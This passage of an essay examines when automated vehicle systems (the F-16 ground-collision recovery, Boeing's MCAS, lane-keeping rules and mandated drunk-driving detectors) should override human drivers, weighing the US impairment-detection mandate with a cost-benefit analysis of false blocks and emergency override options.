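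In 2016 the Air Force released a video of a student pilot who had passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. His instructor shouted at him to recover as the aircraft dived, and its automatic recovery system pulled it out of the dive. By 2019 the Air Force credited the system with saving eight pilots in seven aircraft, and the count has risen since.

These saves rarely override the pilot's choice, even when the pilot is conscious, because a disoriented pilot who is diving but believes he is level still wants to stay in the air. The system comes closest to overriding a pilot when he is flying low on purpose and it reacts too early, which the second requirement is meant to prevent.

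### What made the difference

The two aircraft systems differ in several ways that a designer could copy or avoid:

| | MCAS in 2018 | F-16 system | Regulation 157's exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One sensor | Position, motion and a terrain map, with checks on the data | The car's sensors; one misperception "should not" create a hazard |
| Limit on the act | Repeated while the reading stayed high | One recovery, then control returns | None beyond the presence of the risk |
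| Countermand | Five seconds' relief, or cut-out switches | A switch on the stick | None guaranteed |
| What the person knows | Nothing from the manual | Pilots train with it | No signal required when the car suppresses an input |
| Effect of a false alarm | Pushes the nose towards the ground | Usually pulls up, away from the ground | Can stop a driver from avoiding a danger the car has missed |

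Two cases cannot prove that good evidence, a limited act, an easy way to countermand it and an informed pilot make an override safe, because the cases differ in nearly every respect. The difference in the last row alone might explain much of the contrast. A mistaken climb usually delays a fighter pilot by a few seconds, while a mistaken dive soon after take-off can kill everyone on board, however well designed the rest of the system is. The systems also had different purposes, since MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle properly, not to rescue anyone.

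The cases are also a biased sample, because MCAS became famous for failing and the F-16 system for preventing crashes. A fair comparison would need the number of flights, false alarms and missed collisions for many systems, including little-known ones.

Comparisons between crews in the MCAS case are more informative. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with a similarly false sensor reading. They used the cut-out switches and landed safely, which suggests that a working way to override a system can compensate for the false data it acts on. But they also had a third pilot in the cockpit to help, an advantage the crew that crashed did not have. The Ethiopian crew had the information that the Lion Air crew lacked and used the same switches, but they crashed too. Telling people how to stop a system is therefore not enough if they have to do it quickly, amid other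 alarms, and then correct what it has done.

The original design relied on pilots to diagnose the fault and disable MCAS. The 2020 changes keep each MCAS mistake small enough for pilots to correct by pulling on the column, which they would do anyway. The same principle would suit the lane keeping rule. A car could resist a dangerous turn of the wheel strongly enough to stop an inattentive driver. But it could give way to a driver who is looking at the road and keeps turning, unless it has strong evidence that someone else is in the way. It should also tell the driver why it is resisting, because a driver who learns that there is a motorcyclist on her left will probably stop turning.

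## A car that will not start for an impaired driver: error rates and harm to others

A car can also protect other people by refusing to start for a drunk driver. The US Congress ordered a safety standard for this technology in section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law on 15 November 2021. Five years later there is still no standard, mainly because nobody has shown that a detector can stop drunk drivers without also stopping too many sober ones.

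### What the law asks for

The task fell to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, quotes the three designs that the law accepts:

- The car monitors how someone drives and identifies whether they may be impaired.
- The car detects whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, 0.08 grams per decilitre.
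- The car does both.

The detection must be accurate and passive. NHTSA takes "passive" to mean that it works without the driver doing anything, so an ignition interlock, which makes a convicted drunk driver blow into a tube before the engine will start, would not qualify.

Once the car detects impairment, it must "prevent or limit" driving. CBT News' *controversial kill switch mandate lives on* notes that this could mean a car that won't start or one that only moves slowly. A car that won't start is a refusal if the driver is outside a city bar with taxis waiting, since she can still get home, but it works as a block if she is in a remote car park at two in the morning.

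The first two designs would make different mistakes. A breath sensor should not flag a tired nurse as drunk, but a camera that watches her eyes might. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), an early notice that asked the public for information, states that engineers have no agreed definition of impairment. It covers drowsiness and distraction as well as alcohol, but leaves out other drugs because the technology is immature and there are no test protocols. It adds that a car may be able to help a drowsy or distracted driver pay attention again, but may not be able to make a drunk driver less drunk. That is a good reason to warn the nurse first and reserve blocking for alcohol.

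### Why there is no standard

The law set a deadline of November 2024 for the standard and allows up to three more years if the standard cannot yet meet the general requirements for vehicle safety rules. In its February 2026 report, NHTSA says it remains committed to issuing the standard but gives several reasons for the delay.

No car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. A research programme that NHTSA runs with the car industry has produced breath sensors, which several states are testing in their own vehicles, but the driver has to breathe towards the sensor. Most camera systems look for drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. Error rates near the legal limit are still unacceptably high.

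A standard also needs a test that manufacturers can use to determine with certainty whether their cars will pass. NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but has no production cars with alcohol sensors to try it on. The agency also hasn't decided what a car should do when it detects an impaired driver. Preventing the driver from setting off would probably work, but stopping the car in a traffic lane could cause a crash. The report gives no date for a rule.

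### The dispute in Congress

Opponents have tried to stop the standard by cutting off its funding. On 22 January 2026, the House of Representatives rejected an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, that would have barred spending on section 24220. The vote was 164 to 268, as the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026) records. According to Carscoops, 57 Republicans voted against the amendment and four Democrats voted for it.

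The opponents did better in committee. In May, *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri* (Burlison, 2026) proposed repealing the section. In June, the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 to approve a transport funding bill that included a ban on spending (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’*, 2026). The text printed by the U.S. Congress would still let the government study ways to prevent drunk driving, but not technology in the car that monitors "biometric, or behavioral data". A car cannot passively detect a drunk driver without monitoring their body or behaviour, so this would leave very little to study.

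The ban was not law at the start of December 2026. Congress had not agreed on full-year funding, and as of late November it had until 11 December to extend the temporary arrangement (Johnson, 2026, *Appropriations Chair Collins Releases FY27 HUD Spending Bill Ahead of Thanksgiving Recess*). Section 24220 therefore remains in force, but carmakers do not have to do anything yet. As of October, NHTSA had not formally proposed a rule (Fix, 2026, *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*).

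### The case for and against

Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), a campaign group that fought for the law, compares the technology to seat belts and airbags. MADD's *HALT Drunk Driving Law* cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year, including people outside the drunk driver's car. MADD expects the cost to be small, at a few dollars where a car already has a suitable camera, or $150 to $200 at first for a breath sensor.

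MADD also argues that the technology already exists. One supplier announced in September 2025 that its cameras could detect drunkenness, and another says its system will be in two Japanese models in 2028. NHTSA could accept all this and still be right to wait, because a detector that works in most cases can still make far too many mistakes across a whole country. MADD promises a normal driving experience "except for those attempting to drive drunk", which would be true only if the detector never stopped a sober driver. The estimate of 10,000 lives also applies to a law in full effect, which would take many years because old cars without detectors would stay on the road.

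Massie calls the technology "unworkable", according to Blaze Media. The Daily Signal's *The Pitfalls of Government-Mandated Car Kill Switches* adds that higher prices could keep people in older, less safe cars. It also quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, as saying that even a system with 99.9% accuracy could produce a million false positives a day, and that one could involve somebody trying to reach a hospital.

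Other opponents' weakest argument is that officials could switch off a car remotely. Reason Foundation's *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn’t ready* opposes the mandate but says that nobody is designing the technology that way. MADD (2026) points out that the law does not authorise remote shutdown, tracking or access to driving data. But a lack of authorisation is not a ban, and a manufacturer might still keep the readings. NHTSA could address this worry by writing a ban into the standard.

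### What changes when others are at risk

Unlike the man at Mill's bridge, who risks only his own life, a drunk driver also endangers passengers, pedestrians and people in other cars, so the harm principle supports stopping him. The car does not have to check whether he understands the danger or how much getting home matters to him. He should not be able to override the block by accepting the risk, because he cannot accept it on behalf of the other people he endangers.

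Some of the benefit is still paternalistic, because about 60% of the people killed in US drunk-driving crashes in recent years were the drunk drivers themselves. A soft paternalist can count many of those deaths toward the case for the override too, because alcohol makes the choice to drive less voluntary.

The harm principle gives no direct reason to stop a sober driver, because she was not about to hurt anyone. Any justification for stopping her by mistake has to be that everyone should accept an occasional wrongful block so that the system can keep drunk drivers off the road. Air passengers accept security queues on similar grounds, though hardly any of them carry weapons. This argument depends on how many sober people the system stops and how much being stopped harms them.

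### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the chance that the driver is impaired, *H* the harm that a correct block averts and *C* the cost of a wrongful block. Blocking has an expected benefit of *p* × *H* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, so the car should block when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

This is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*), so the worse a wrongful block is, the higher the probability of impairment must be before the car refuses to start.

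NHTSA's report contains enough figures for a rough estimate of *H*. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes in which at least one driver was over the limit, and the agency values each death at about $14.1 million, for a total of $175 billion. The report also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving a year, so the average episode causes about $1,380 of harm. If a wrongful block costs $50, the car should block at any *p* above 3.5%. If it costs $5,000, *p* has to exceed 78%.

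The value of *p* depends on how common drunk driving is as well as on the detector's accuracy. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and about one in 1,800 involves an impaired driver. A detector that caught 99.9% of impaired drivers and wrongly stopped 0.1% of sober ones would correctly block about 127 million trips a year and wrongly block about 227 million. That would make *p* 127 / (127 + 227), or about 36%, so most of the drivers it stopped would be sober.

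Blocking would still be worthwhile if each wrongful block cost less than about $770, the $175 billion of harm divided by 227 million wrongful blocks. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy both ways | Sober trips blocked | Impaired episodes missed | Blocks that are correct | Blocking pays if a wrongful block costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 11.3 billion | 6.4 million | 1% | $15 |
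| 99% | 2.3 billion | 1.3 million | 5% | $76 |
| 99.9% | 227 million | 127,000 | 36% | $770 |
| 99.99% | 23 million | 12,700 | 85% | $7,700 |

A sober person who drives twice a day would be wrongly blocked about three times every four years at 99.9% accuracy, but about seven times a year at 99%. A taxi and a late arrival might cost her $50, which is below the limit in both rows. But a worse outcome, such as a lost day's pay, could exceed the $76 limit. NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to come close to 99.9% accuracy.

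The agency's own estimate is lower than these figures. Its report says that 99.9% accuracy could lead to "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both wrongful blocks and missed drunk drivers, but 0.1% of 227 billion trips is 227 million. Carlson's million a day would be 365 million a year. NHTSA does not explain how it reached its range, but the range would make sense for the first years of a standard. If only one trip in 20 were in a car with a detector, there would be about 11 million wrongful blocks a year.

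The same detector would do much better among people who often drive drunk. Suppose convicted drunk drivers were over the limit on one trip in 50 (an invented figure). At 99.9% accuracy, about 95% of blocks would then be correct. This is a strong argument for starting with people who have convictions, as interlock laws already do. A car could also raise its estimate of *p* late on a Saturday night, but then its mistakes would mainly affect nurses, bar staff and others who work at night.

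### How far to trust the sum

The figures come from different years (2020 for impaired episodes, 2022 for trips and 2023 for deaths), and an episode is not the same as a trip. If each episode covered two trips, about 53% of blocks would be correct instead of 36%, but the limit of $770 would hardly change, because it depends on the total harm and the number of sober trips.

The calculation also assumes that every correct block prevents the harm, but some drivers would borrow an older car or keep trying until the detector made a mistake. If a third of the harm still happened, the limit would fall to about $510. It would fall to $725 if the calculation counted only the 94% of these crashes that NHTSA attributes to alcohol, and to about $310 if it left out the drunk drivers' own deaths. Deaths have also fallen. EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026) reports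 11,904 for 2024, which would lower the limit to about $740.

Other corrections strengthen the case for blocking. The calculation leaves out people who are injured but survive. MADD cites an NHTSA estimate that drunk driving cost society $296 billion in 2019, and using that figure would raise the limit to about $1,300. Accuracy matters more than any of these corrections, since a drop from 99.9% to 99% cuts the limit to a tenth.

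A single accuracy figure also leaves out differences between people. A camera that misreads the eyes of someone with a drooping eyelid might do so every morning, so the car could wrongly block her hundreds of times while most drivers are never wrongly blocked. Errors near the legal limit raise a different problem, because a driver at 0.079 is under a legal limit of 0.08 but not much safer than one at 0.081. A designer could reduce the harm from these errors by having the car slow down or warn the driver when the reading is close to the limit, and refuse to start only when it is far above.

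### A sober driver who has to get away

Suppose a sober woman runs to her car to escape a violent partner, and it wrongly refuses to start. She may die as a result, but the calculation uses the average value of *C*, which rare deaths hardly change. If one wrongful block in a million led to a death, a detector with 99.9% accuracy would cause about 227 deaths of sober people a year. Valued at $14.1 million each, these deaths would add only $14 to the average cost of a wrongful block.

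One defence of the system is that drivers would accept this risk in advance, as with Gerald Dworkin's "social insurance policies". These crashes kill about 5,000 people a year other than the drunk drivers, so the system would be far more likely to save most sober people than to cause their deaths. The defence is much weaker at 99% accuracy, because about 2,270 people would die if the same share of mistakes were fatal. It is also weaker for the woman herself, who knows that she may need to leave in a hurry and so benefits less from the system than other drivers do.

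A calculation of this kind can justify a system that sometimes stops sober people from driving, but not one that gives this woman no way to override it if an override would do little harm to others. Dworkin's demand for the least restrictive means applies more strongly here because she is not a danger to anyone.

The formula also assumes that correctly blocking an impaired driver does no harm. But a woman who has drunk three glasses of wine may still have to escape a wildfire. On average, about one death occurs for every 10,000 episodes of impaired driving, so if staying gives her a one in ten chance of dying, she should drive, even after counting the danger to others. She needs to be able to countermand the block as much as the sober woman does.

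The simplest way for a driver to countermand the block would be to take a second test. The law requires the first detection to be passive, but a driver who disagreed with the result could then blow into a breath sensor. If both tests were 99.9% accurate and their errors were unrelated, wrongful blocks would fall from 227 million a year to about 227,000. The errors would probably be somewhat related, especially if both tests measured breath, so a camera followed by a breath test would be better than two breath tests. A driver who asks for a second test is disputing the evidence, so she isn't asking other people to bear a danger, as she would be if she said that she accepted the risk.

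A breath test does not help a woman fleeing a wildfire or someone too frightened to blow steadily. They would need an emergency button that started the car whatever the detector found. Drunk drivers would press it too, and if a quarter of them did, they would cause about $44 billion of harm that the detector would otherwise have prevented. That is about $193 for each of the 227 million wrongful blocks. On these averages alone, the button would be worth having only if it saved sober drivers more than that per wrongful block.

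A designer could make the emergency start button less attractive to drunk drivers by limiting the car's speed after it is used, though the limit would have to be high enough for a driver to escape a fire or a pursuer. Flashing the hazard lights would warn other drivers, but it would also show a violent partner where a fleeing driver was. Allowing only two emergency starts a year might work better, because a habitual drunk driver would soon use them up. A sober driver would seldom need more than two if the test were 99.9% accurate, even without a second test, but at 99% she might use both within a few months.
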